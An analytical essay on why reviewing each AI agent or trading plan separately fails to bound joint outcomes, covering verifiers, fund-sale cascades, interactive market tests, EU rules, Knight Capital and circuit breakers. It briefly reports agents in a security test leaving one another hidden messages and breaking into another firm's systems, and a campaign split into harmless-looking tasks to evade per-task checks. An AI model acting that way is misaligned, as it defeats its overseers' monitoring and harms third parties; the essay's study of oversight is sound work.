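*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a check with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what an action would cause. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right. The verifier can check the plan itself, so nobody needs to understand how the AI system arrived at it.

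They argue that testing alone is not enough. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to step in. This suggests that it fails less than once in a million miles, but that may stop being true if people drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

A world model therefore has to cover the other drivers, or the other planners. Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours instead, and requiring the verifier to check the plan against every one. The same method works for other complex systems. The model then doesn't have to predict which behaviour another planner will choose, as long as the set includes it. A very wide set is more likely to include that behaviour, but there may be no useful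 plan that passes every check.

Dalrymple had looked for a middle way in an earlier draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad. It requires a plan to do well under every probability distribution in a set. The hope is that the set is narrow enough for useful plans to pass and wide enough for dangerous ones to fail. A commenter on the draft pointed out that much of the proposal depends on this hope, and that if the hope is justified, a small worked example should be possible.

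One objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proven safe over *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent. But an estimate of ε from past data may be too low once the plan is under way, because other planners can notice the plan and change their rules. If ε rises to 0.01, the bound drops to about 37 per cent.

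They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This argument is less convincing when there are several such systems. For example, Holmes could have planned a reliable journey to the Continent if Moriarty had not been planning too.

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme of work on these methods. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the initial focus. The programme also plans to check, while a system is running, whether observations still fit the model. Such a check could reveal that other planners are reacting unexpectedly, but only after they have started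 to do so.

### Ten funds with approved plans

An invented example shows what a reviewer of one plan can miss. In each of two groups, ten funds have approved plans to sell their shares once the market has fallen by a set percentage, the fund's *trigger*. Each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.5 percentage points. In the first group, the triggers run from 3.0 to 6.6 per cent and are 0.4 points apart. In the second, they also start at 3.0 per cent but are 0.6 points apart. Bad news then pushes the market down by 3 per cent.

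| Funds that have sold | Total fall | Next trigger, 0.4 apart | Next trigger, 0.6 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0 (reached) | 3.0 (reached) |
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.4 (reached) | 3.6 (not reached) |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.8 (reached) | |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.2 (reached) | |
| 9 | 7.5% | 6.6 (reached) | |
| 10 | 8.0% | none left | |

In the group with closely spaced triggers, each sale pushes the price past the next trigger, so all ten funds sell and the 3 per cent fall becomes 8 per cent. In the other group, the fall stops at 3.5 per cent.

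Both groups include a fund with a trigger of 4.2. The fund's plan is the same in both, but the fund sells in one group and never sells in the other. A reviewer could not work out from the plan alone which group the fund is in.

The widely spaced group isn't safe either. If the initial fall is 4 per cent instead of 3, the first two sales take it to 5 per cent, which is past the triggers at 4.2 and 4.8. Eventually all ten funds sell, and the market ends up 9 per cent down. A reviewer who knew all ten plans but tested them only with a 3 per cent fall would have missed this.

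### The argument against separate review

The example fits a more general argument:

1. The outcome of a plan depends on all the plans in force.
2. Some of the other plans depend on this one, or on forecasts of it.
3. The reviewer does not know the other plans.
4. So approving each plan separately does not limit how bad the joint outcome can be.

How far premise 1 holds depends on what the plans share. The ten funds share a market in which each sale moves the price noticeably. Two agents that work on different machines for different customers may hardly affect each other, in which case reviewing each plan on its own misses little.

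Premise 2 is true of the funds, since each responds to a price that the others' sales have moved. But the conclusion holds without it. If all ten funds had fixed plans to sell on the same Tuesday, none would be reacting to another, and a reviewer who saw one plan still wouldn't know how much they would sell in total. A reviewer can often learn about fixed habits from records. Premise 2 matters because it makes those records less useful, since the other funds may respond to a new plan in ways they have never needed to before.

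Premise 3 is often only partly true. A reviewer who does not know any of the triggers may still know that there are ten funds and that each sale lowers the price by half a percentage point. The reviewer can then work out that a 3 per cent fall will grow to 8 per cent at most. Some reviewers know much more, and they could learn more still through disclosure.

Separate approvals don't by themselves guarantee a good joint outcome, but this doesn't imply that the outcome will be bad. Separate reviews can provide a guarantee if they all enforce a suitable common rule. Dalrymple and colleagues describe proofs that split a safety claim about a whole system into claims about its parts, with a contract specifying what each part may pass on to the others.

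Such a contract could have the funds sell gradually instead of at triggers. Suppose each fund's selling may lower the price by at most 0.05 points for every point the market has fallen. Ten funds together then have a loop gain of at most 0.5, so a 3 per cent fall grows to at most 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 6 per cent. With twenty funds the loop gain could reach 1, and the contract would no longer guarantee a limit on the fall. Each reviewer can therefore check one fund's plan without seeing the others, provided someone keeps track of how many funds there are.

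### Safe agents in unsafe groups

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, makes a similar case about AI agents. It points out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Agents that each serve their owners faithfully can still conflict if the owners want different things. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network, and a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. The report classifies these risks and gives examples, but doesn't estimate how common they are. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare when it came out.

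By August 2026 the foundation had real incidents to examine. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, its research strategist, Will Anderson, concludes from them that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. In one incident, a hacking group using AI agents to spy divided the work into tasks that looked harmless, and the checks on individual tasks did not stop it. In another, AI agents taking a security test left one another messages where nobody had meant them to, and broke into another company's systems. Some used methods that others had shared, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it.

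The spying campaign is good evidence against separate review, because the harm came from how the tasks combined. The break-in is harder to interpret. The company running the test had deliberately switched off its monitoring and was using models less likely to refuse such work. Anderson also notes that agents would probably have found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged behaviour that had begun without it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that conformity can make a population of agents misaligned even when developers have aligned each model individually.

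*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read a company's secrets but can't send anything out, and another can publish on the web but can't read the secrets. Neither can leak a secret alone, but they can if they exchange messages. This happens whenever a forbidden result needs two abilities and each agent has only one of them.

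As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is not new, and security specialists have known about such combinations for decades. Spera has a commercial interest, since a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools, 42.6 per cent included a step with two or more prerequisites. This suggests that the structure behind the proof is common, but not that dangerous combinations are.

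The proof also suggests a remedy. If a reviewer has a complete list of the agents' abilities and of what each combination makes possible, a computer can quickly work out everything the group could do, but a complete list is hard to get.

A reviewer who looks at each plan separately can also reject one that would help. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, note that good or bad behaviour by the parts need not have the same effect on the whole. An eleventh fund that planned to buy heavily after a 3 per cent fall might look reckless on its own. But if its purchase cancelled the first sale, the fall would stop there, because the price would never reach the next trigger.

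### Approving only what is safe under every response

A reviewer can be cautious and approve only plans whose results are acceptable whatever the other planners do. This works well for some software. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems, which withstood repeated attempts by security experts to break into real systems that used it, including a helicopter. A proof that covers every input a program can receive also covers any input another planner might send.

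The same standard is much more restrictive for the funds. Suppose a fund with all its money in shares must not lose more than 5 per cent, and plans to sell after a fall of 4.2 per cent. In the worst case, the other nine funds sell first and the price is already down 7.5 per cent when this one starts to sell, so the reviewer must reject the plan. But a plan to hold the shares also fails, because the fund could still lose 7.5 per cent. Once the market has fallen by 3 per cent, neither selling nor holding keeps the loss within 5 per cent under every response by the other funds.

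A reviewer can avoid this by asking how much worse a plan makes things than doing nothing. Ammann mentions such comparisons as one way to write a safety specification. They are fairer to a fund caught in somebody else's crash, but they can make dangerous plans look harmless.

In the closely spaced group, removing the fund with the trigger of 3.0 would prevent the other nine sales, so its plan adds 5 points to the fall. If an eleventh fund also plans to sell at 3.0, the total fall becomes 8.5 per cent, but removing any one fund, including either of the two with a trigger of 3.0, reduces it by only half a point, because the other ten would still sell. A reviewer who approved every plan that adds at most half a point would approve all eleven.

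### Approving only small plans

A reviewer who approves only small plans can't be sure that they will provoke no response, because that depends on how close the others' triggers are, which the reviewer doesn't know. If each of the original ten sales lowered the price by 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the first would take the fall to 3.05 per cent, well short of the next trigger at 3.4. But 100 funds of that size with triggers 0.04 points apart would again turn a 3 per cent fall into 8 per cent.

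A size limit on each plan also gives planners a reason to split large plans into small ones, much as the hackers split their campaign into harmless-looking tasks. The reviewer therefore needs a limit on the total size as well, and a way to tell which plans belong together. Both requirements weaken the rule's main advantage, which is that a reviewer can look at one plan at a time.

### Assuming that the others are in equilibrium

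A reviewer could assume that the other planners respond sensibly and that everyone ends up in an equilibrium, instead of allowing for every response. But there may be several equilibria. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an example with two countries whose AI systems have each detected a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off.

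An earlier result by other researchers makes waiting look like the natural choice. If an AI system is unsure whether its action would help or harm, and trusts a person to stop it only when it would do harm, it does at least as well by waiting. In the cable example, a system that is alone, because the other has switched itself off, gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting. So each passes a separate test of whether it defers to people. When both are running, the payoffs are (A's first):

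| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

The systems are in equilibrium if both wait or if both act. If A assigns probability *p* to B acting, its expected payoff is 4 − *p* from acting and 6 − 4*p* from waiting, so it waits only if *p* is below two thirds. The outcome depends on each system's prediction of what the other will do, and testing one system alone doesn't reveal that.

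The payoffs are invented, and systems that each defer on their own may still defer when they are together. Agrawal and colleagues found that a pair of systems keeps deferring under some kinds of beliefs. A reviewer could require a plan to be acceptable in every equilibrium, which is less strict than requiring it to be acceptable under every response. But in the cable example, this would mean rejecting both systems if it would be unacceptable for them to act at the same time. Planners that are still learning may also not be in equilibrium.

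### Choosing plans that need no forecast

Some plans don't require predicting what others will do. The fund that must not lose more than 5 per cent could put only 60 per cent of its money into shares and keep the rest in cash. An 8 per cent fall would then cost it 4.8 per cent, so it would not have to sell or guess when the other funds will. If all ten funds did this, none would be forced to sell and the fall would stay at 3 per cent.

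The drawback is that in ordinary years the fund gives up 40 per cent of whatever shares earn above the interest on cash. It also still needs a rough estimate of how far the market could fall. With twenty selling funds instead of ten, a 3 per cent fall could become 13 per cent, and a fund with 60 per cent in shares would lose 7.8 per cent. But the number of funds and the size of their holdings are much easier to estimate than the exact point at which each will sell.

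### Whether a more capable reviewer would help

Even the most capable reviewer needs information about the other plans. No reviewer could work out how the other nine funds would behave from the plan with the 4.2 trigger alone, but anyone with the full list of triggers could do so by addition. Ability matters more when the reviewer lacks that list but has records from which to infer the others' rules, as Eisen did with the booksellers.

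A reviewer does not always have to be as capable as the planner, because it could demand that the planner supply a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to do it. But the proof covers only the responses included in the world model. As the other planners improve, they may notice more, react faster and find moves that nobody had listed. The world model then has to include more responses, and fewer plans will pass.

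*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that every program for predicting whether agents are safe is wrong about some agent. That agent runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts. A better program can be right about this agent, but another agent can make it fail in the same way. A reviewer may be able to avoid the problem by keeping its program secret, because an agent has to be able to run the program to contradict it.

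Even when nobody is trying to defeat the reviewer, checking an agent can be extremely slow. An agent that remembers its last ten inputs, each a digit from 0 to 9, can be in roughly 10 billion states. Franco and Gershenson show that a reviewer who can only run the agent may have to check all of them, and each additional input it remembers multiplies that number by ten. In the worst case, reading the agent's code does not remove the difficulty. These agents are specially constructed, however, and ordinary ones may be much easier to check.

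Drexler's restatement holds that safety tools can be as capable as the systems they protect against. A reviewer could then keep up with the planners it has to predict, but its predictions may not improve if those planners advance at the same rate. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models make the problems of interaction worse. It reports that, across several model families and sizes, results depended on the order in which agents spoke, and early judgements spread whether or not they were correct. Anthropic's conflict tests suggest otherwise, since its newer agents mostly agreed on truces. As the other planners improve, review probably becomes easier when they can gain by agreeing, and harder when one can gain by surprising another.

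A capable reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose 5 per cent of a planner's proposals are dangerous, and a reviewer running on the same model misses 60 per cent of these because it shares the planner's blind spots. Dangerous proposals that get through then make up 3 per cent of the total. If a weaker reviewer misses only 30 per cent because its blind spots are different, that figure falls to 1.5 per cent. For this reason, Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

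## Testing a plan against systems that respond

A reviewer who cannot predict how other systems will react to a plan can test it before approving it. The usual test is a *backtest*, which runs the plan on recorded data, so the other systems cannot respond to it. An *interactive simulation* runs the plan alongside simulated systems that respond to it as it runs.

### A large sale at recorded prices

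Suppose a fund plans to sell a million shares in ten lots of 100,000, with a pause after each, and tests the plan on data from a day when the price stayed at $50. The simplest backtest counts every share as sold at the recorded price. A better one matches each lot against the recorded offers to buy. Say each lot uses up the best offers and pushes the price down by 10 cents, so its shares sell for an average of 5 cents below the lot's starting price. During the pause, recorded orders refill the book and the price returns to $50. The last row of the table shows what happens if buyers notice the selling and lower their bids, so the price recovers only half of each drop.

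| Assumption | Average price | Cost of selling | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share sells at the recorded price | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| Recorded orders refill the book after each lot | $49.95 | $50,000 | $49.90 |
| Half of each drop remains | $49.725 | $275,000 | $49.45 |

The price recovers in the second row because people placed the recorded orders on a day when nobody was selling a million shares, so the backtest keeps showing bids at $50 whatever the fund does. Besides getting the fund's costs wrong, the backtest can miss other programs' reactions. If another fund's program sells once the price reaches $49.70, the fifth lot would trigger it, but in the backtest the price never gets that low.

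Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared the two kinds of test in one simulator. For the backtest, they replayed an hour of recorded orders for one stock and inserted a purchase twice as large as the best offer to sell. They repeated this 100 times, starting at different moments. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path.

For the interactive simulation, they created 100 simple traders, each with a rough estimate of what the share was worth. An extra trader then bought every share on offer within 1 per cent of the best price. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the purchase and once without, so any difference was due to the purchase. This time the price settled at a new level, partly because the purchase changed what the other traders held, and therefore what they would pay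 for more shares.

The researchers did not conclude that the interactive result was more realistic. Nobody can rerun a real market with one order removed, so they had no true result to compare it with. Their simulated traders were also very crude.

### Simulators that react too much

Backtests remain common in research. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) acknowledges that nobody in its recorded data reprices or withdraws in response to the programs under test, which amounts to assuming the programs' trades barely affect the price. That assumption may be reasonable for small orders. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) also uses replay, which captures an order's direct effect on the book but leaves other traders' orders unchanged.

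Newer simulators try to reproduce the market's response to a trader's orders. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, started from a model in which the chance of each type of order depends on the current state of the book. That model did not react to a large order after it was complete. They added a running total of recent buying minus selling, with less weight on older trades. Net buying makes sales more likely, and net selling makes purchases more likely. The price then partly falls back after a large purchase, as it does in real markets. They warn that a simulator without this kind of feedback overstates profits and understates risk.

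Another approach is to train a neural network on an exchange's messages and let it generate the rest of the market. *TradeFM* (2026) describes such a model, in which artificial sell orders lower the price and buy orders raise it. To find out how realistic these responses are, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested five similar networks on five American shares. They compared the responses with a regularity found in many real markets, the square-root law:

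price change = Y × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Y is about 0.5. If a share's daily volatility is 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1 per cent, and an order four times as large moves it by 0.2 per cent.

All five networks responded too strongly to a series of 100 inserted orders. For the chipmaker AMD, Y was between 2.2 and 8.6, or roughly 4 to 17 times the real figure. The price change also grew faster than the square root of the order size. After a real large order, the price reverses about a third of its move fairly soon and about half eventually. None of the networks credibly reproduced this reversal.

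A trading program trained in such a market would learn the wrong habits. For instance, if a price change never fades, the program gains nothing by pausing to let buyers return, but the fund selling a million shares could save money by doing so.

A simulation can also look realistic but respond unrealistically. An exact replay passes every test of resemblance to ordinary trading because it is a recording of ordinary trading, but it cannot respond at all. Among the five networks, those that best imitated ordinary trading in Microsoft shares tended to respond least realistically, though five is a small sample.

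### Choices in an interactive test

The choice of other participants largely determines what a test can find. Traders who act almost at random show how a market absorbs an order, but they will not deliberately exploit a plan. Testing for exploitation requires at least one participant trained to profit at the plan's expense. Testers can also combine methods, as the prediction-market study did with recorded orders and one trained trader that kept adapting to the programs under test.

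The tester also has to decide whether to let the other systems learn during the test. If their rules are fixed, the test shows only their first response. For example, one traffic service might pass a test in which the other's forecast never changes. If the other systems can learn, the test may have to run for a very long time, and the result may depend on when it stops. Running the test both ways helps separate problems that appear immediately from those that develop as the other systems adapt.

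Many tests include only one copy of the plan, which is unrealistic if several firms buy the same software or use the same AI model. Tests should vary the number of copies, up to the largest number that could plausibly be in use.

Starting conditions matter too. Among the ten funds, a first fall of 4 per cent set off sales that a fall of 3 per cent did not. Repeating a test with new random numbers is no substitute for varying the conditions. Nigmatulin and colleagues found that with fewer than five trading days of data, their estimates often looked more precise than those from the full 20 days, but the margins of error contained the full-sample figure only 40 to 68 per cent of the time.

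Finally, the tester has to define failure before seeing the results. A plan can make money for its owner while causing a crash, so the owner's profit is not enough to judge it by. The tester can measure the harm by comparing each run with one without any copies of the plan. Removing only one copy can hide the harm, as it did with the eleven funds.

### Varying how many participants use the plan

A small invented market shows how to look for a dangerous number of copies. Bad news has pushed a share 1 per cent below its true value. A fraction *s* of the participants use the plan under review, which sells after a fall and buys after a rise. Everyone else buys when the share is cheap and sells when it is dear. If y(t) is how far the price is below the true value in round *t*, in percentage points, then

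y(t+1) = y(t) + 4s × (y(t) − y(t−1)) − 0.2(1 − s) × y(t)

If everybody used the plan, a 1-point fall in one round would cause selling that lowered the price another 4 points in the next. If nobody did, the others would close a fifth of the gap each round. The price starts at its true value, so y(−1) is 0 and y(0) is 1.

Users of the plan also buy as the price recovers, which can carry it above the true value before it falls again. The table shows how far below that value the price is at its first low and at its second:

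| Participants using the plan | First low | Second low |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | none |
| 5% | 1.01 | none |
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.89 | 0.34 |
| 24% | 2.44 | 1.76 |
| 26% | 2.84 | 3.90 |
| 30% | 4.17 | about 22 |
| 50% | price keeps falling | |

A test with only a few users finds nothing wrong. As the share of users, *s*, rises, the first low deepens gradually, with no obvious break between 24 and 26 per cent. But the second low is shallower than the first at 24 per cent and deeper at 26 per cent. The swings die away below 25 per cent and grow above it, because the loop gain of the plan's response to its own trades, 4*s*, reaches 1 at 25 per cent. The second low comes about 20 rounds after the news, so a test that stopped after ten rounds would miss the change from shrinking to growing swings.

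A tester who did not know the formula could find this point by trying widely spaced values of *s*, then closer ones wherever the outcome changed most. The tester would then repeat the search with other assumptions. If the plan's effect on the price is 3 instead of 4, the critical share is a third, and if the effect is 6, the critical share is a sixth. A reviewer who knows only that the effect is between 3 and 6 can rule out growing swings while fewer than a sixth of participants use the plan. If the share is between a sixth and a third, the test cannot show whether the swings would grow.

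More elaborate simulated markets can also change abruptly. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) finds three regimes, called collapsed, continuous and frozen, and the market can respond very differently to the same trading strategy in each.

### What regulators require

In the European Union, a trading firm must test its programs before it uses them or substantially changes them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires the firm's testing methods to ensure that a program does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the program's use. The firm must also run *conformance tests*, which check that a program exchanges data and orders correctly with the trading venue.

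Under a companion rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a trading venue must offer its members either dummy securities to practise on or a realistic simulation that includes disorderly conditions. Members don't have to use either, but they must certify that they have tested their programs against disorderly trading and explain how they tested them. The venue doesn't have to check the results or whether the tests were adequate.

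The European Commission also requires firms to test every year whether their systems can withstand heavier order flow or market stress. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, a firm's systems should cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This protects against a firm's own computers failing in a market crash, but it does not show whether the firm's trading would make the crash worse.

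Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their programs on past periods of market stress, some on invented scenarios and some on both. Some firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few scenarios, and firms that used other companies' programs relied on the supplier's tests. The FCA praised firms for starting with small, closely watched trades in the live market.

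These tests answer different questions:

| Test | What it can reveal | Do others respond to the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Faulty orders or data handling | No |
| Test at double volume | Overloaded systems | No |
| Replay of a past crash | How the program behaves under stress | No |
| Small live trades | Faults in real use | Yes, but only to small orders |
| Interactive simulation | How the full plan affects simulated participants | Yes, within the simulation |

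A program could pass the first four kinds of test and still cause growing swings once a quarter of the market used it. The EU rule against contributing to disorderly trading seems to call for the fifth kind, but it does not specify how many other users of the same program a firm should include, and a firm may have no way of finding out how many there are.

Firms also have to decide when to retest programs that keep learning. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested, and recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. It doesn't recommend retesting when competitors retrain theirs, though that could also make an old result out of date. When it announced the briefing, ESMA (2026) listed testing among the areas where national supervisors' practices had diverged.

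### Tests with AI agents

Central banks have begun to build interactive tests of their own. In April 2026 the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was simulating risks from AI, focusing on herding that could deepen a sell-off, Andy Bruce reported for Reuters. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will place portfolio managers based on large language models in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026).

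The project is meant to show what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, the researchers will also examine whether the managers amplify stress and whether interventions change their behaviour. They plan to produce a working simulator and a report. The project page, last updated on the day of the launch, gives no results.

The comparison could help explain where risk comes from. If both kinds of manager sell together, the likely cause is something they share, such as limits on losses. If only the language-model managers sell together, the most likely cause is their common model. Further runs with different models and prompts would then be needed to separate the model's effect from that of its instructions.

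Existing tests of AI agents cover parts of this, but Anthropic, the Federal Reserve economists and the pricing researchers used small groups or put every agent on the same model. We can therefore learn little from their results about what happens as one model gradually spreads through a large and varied market. Reviewers could study that with the design that raises the share of users, by varying how many agents use the model instead of how many use the plan.

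### Simulated participants are forecasts

The main objection to interactive tests is that they still depend on forecasts, because every simulated participant is a forecast of how some real planner would behave. A tester who knew the other planners' reaction rules could build an accurate simulation but would have less need for it.

Records of past behaviour only partly fill the gap, and the results of Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest that a model trained on records can be much less accurate in cases they don't cover. The networks' responses were about 24 to 100 times too strong for the one share missing from the training data, compared with 4 to 17 times for AMD. The other planners may also change after the test, especially if the new plan costs them money.

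Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents will make this harder. In his view, the agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to understand or reliably anticipate them because they represent the world so differently. If he is right, simulated traders written by hand will be poor substitutes for AI agents. A tester can avoid that problem by using the actual models in the simulation, but only if the tester can obtain them, and only until their owners replace them.

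If many firms test their plans on the same simulator, the plans could all share its errors. If the simulated buyers return too readily after prices fall, every firm will approve plans that depend on those buyers, and the plans will fail together. Using several simulators with different weaknesses would reduce this risk.

Even so, an unrealistic simulation can be enough to reject a plan. A plan that causes a crash among simple participants whose behaviour is plausible is not safe under every response, and its planner has to explain why real participants would behave differently. Passing the simulation supports a narrower conclusion. If none of 300 independent runs fails, the failure rate under the simulated conditions is probably below 1 per cent, since a rate of 1 per cent or more would produce 300 clean runs less than 5 per cent of the time. That figure applies to a range of possible competitors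 only if the tester draws the competitors' rules afresh for each run, and even then only to the kinds of rule the tester included.

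## Limits and stops for when the forecast fails

A plan can pass every interactive test and still fail in the live market, where other participants may react in ways no tester simulated. A reviewer who cannot rule this out may still be able to approve the plan by limiting what it can do, which bounds the damage even if nobody predicted the cause.

### What a limit can bound

Suppose a reviewer lets a trading program hold at most $10 million of shares. If those shares lose 8 per cent of their value, the program loses at most $800,000, whatever the cause. A cap on trading speed gives people time to step in. If the program may trade at most $200,000 a minute, and a person takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the program can add at most $1 million to its position. A price limit blocks trades too far from the current price, such as the one-cent sales of Accenture shares in May 2010.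 The reviewer can also set conditions under which the program must stop, such as a maximum daily loss, and name a person or system with the power to stop it.

Checking these limits requires only the program's own orders and positions and the current price. But the limits protect the program's owner better than they protect everyone else. As with a rule that approves only small plans, someone also has to limit the total across programs.

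A limit must also keep working when the program fails. It is safest in a separate system just before orders reach the market, because a fault can bypass any earlier check.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty program sent orders for about 45 minutes and nothing stopped it automatically. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

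The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with that setting, and seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had filled the original ones. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion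 of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but the monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and could not block orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

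The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. A rough calculation shows how much money such a connection might have saved. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $148 million a minute, and Knight eventually lost about 6.9 per cent of their value.

| Time until the router stops | Positions | Loss at 6.9% |
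|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds (limit reached) | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6,650 million | $460 million |

The early losses would probably have been even smaller, because a small position costs less to sell. But if a person had taken five minutes to find and stop the router, the firm would still have lost about $50 million.

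Other traders surely reacted to Knight's orders. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. But the fault did not depend on those reactions, because the router would have kept sending orders whatever anyone else did. Knight could have found the fault by comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left, or by having a second technician check the installation. The case is mainly a failure of control, and a competent review of this one system could have prevented it. In the booksellers' case, reviewing only one seller's system could not have revealed the loop gain of 1.268.

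The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to block orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its controls under that rule, but the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### Halting a whole market

A market-wide *circuit breaker* stops all trading after a large fall in prices. It responds to the joint result of firms' actions, whereas a limit on one firm cannot take account of what the others are doing. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and industry advisers, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from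 the previous close now stops trading in American shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends it for the day.

Such a halt works even if nobody knows which system is faulty, or whether any is. But it also shuts out buyers who might have ended the fall, and people with ordinary reasons to trade. A firm can set a tight limit because a false alarm interrupts only its own business. A market-wide limit has to be looser, so it may miss the kind of event it was meant to stop. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent then needed to trigger a halt, so the only general pause was the five-second one in the E-mini.

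Exchanges can also forbid trades outside a price range while allowing trades within it. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested both methods in a simulated market with mistaken orders. With the same price range and time settings, they prevented a fall about equally well. The simulation covered a single stock, and prices often fall for reasons other than mistaken orders.

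### 24 August 2015

After the 2010 crash, American exchanges also began to pause trading in single shares and funds whose prices moved too far too quickly. On Monday 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, they did so 1,278 times. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

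Traders value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes after the official opening, trading had started in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to SEC staff findings reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

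Suppose a fund is invested equally in 100 stocks, and 20 of them are not trading. If each of the 20 could be worth anything from its last price to 20 per cent less, the fund's value is uncertain by 4 per cent. A market maker who normally bids within a few cents of that value has to bid several per cent lower or stay out. In the opening minutes that day, the number of fund shares on offer near the best prices was more than 90 per cent below normal.

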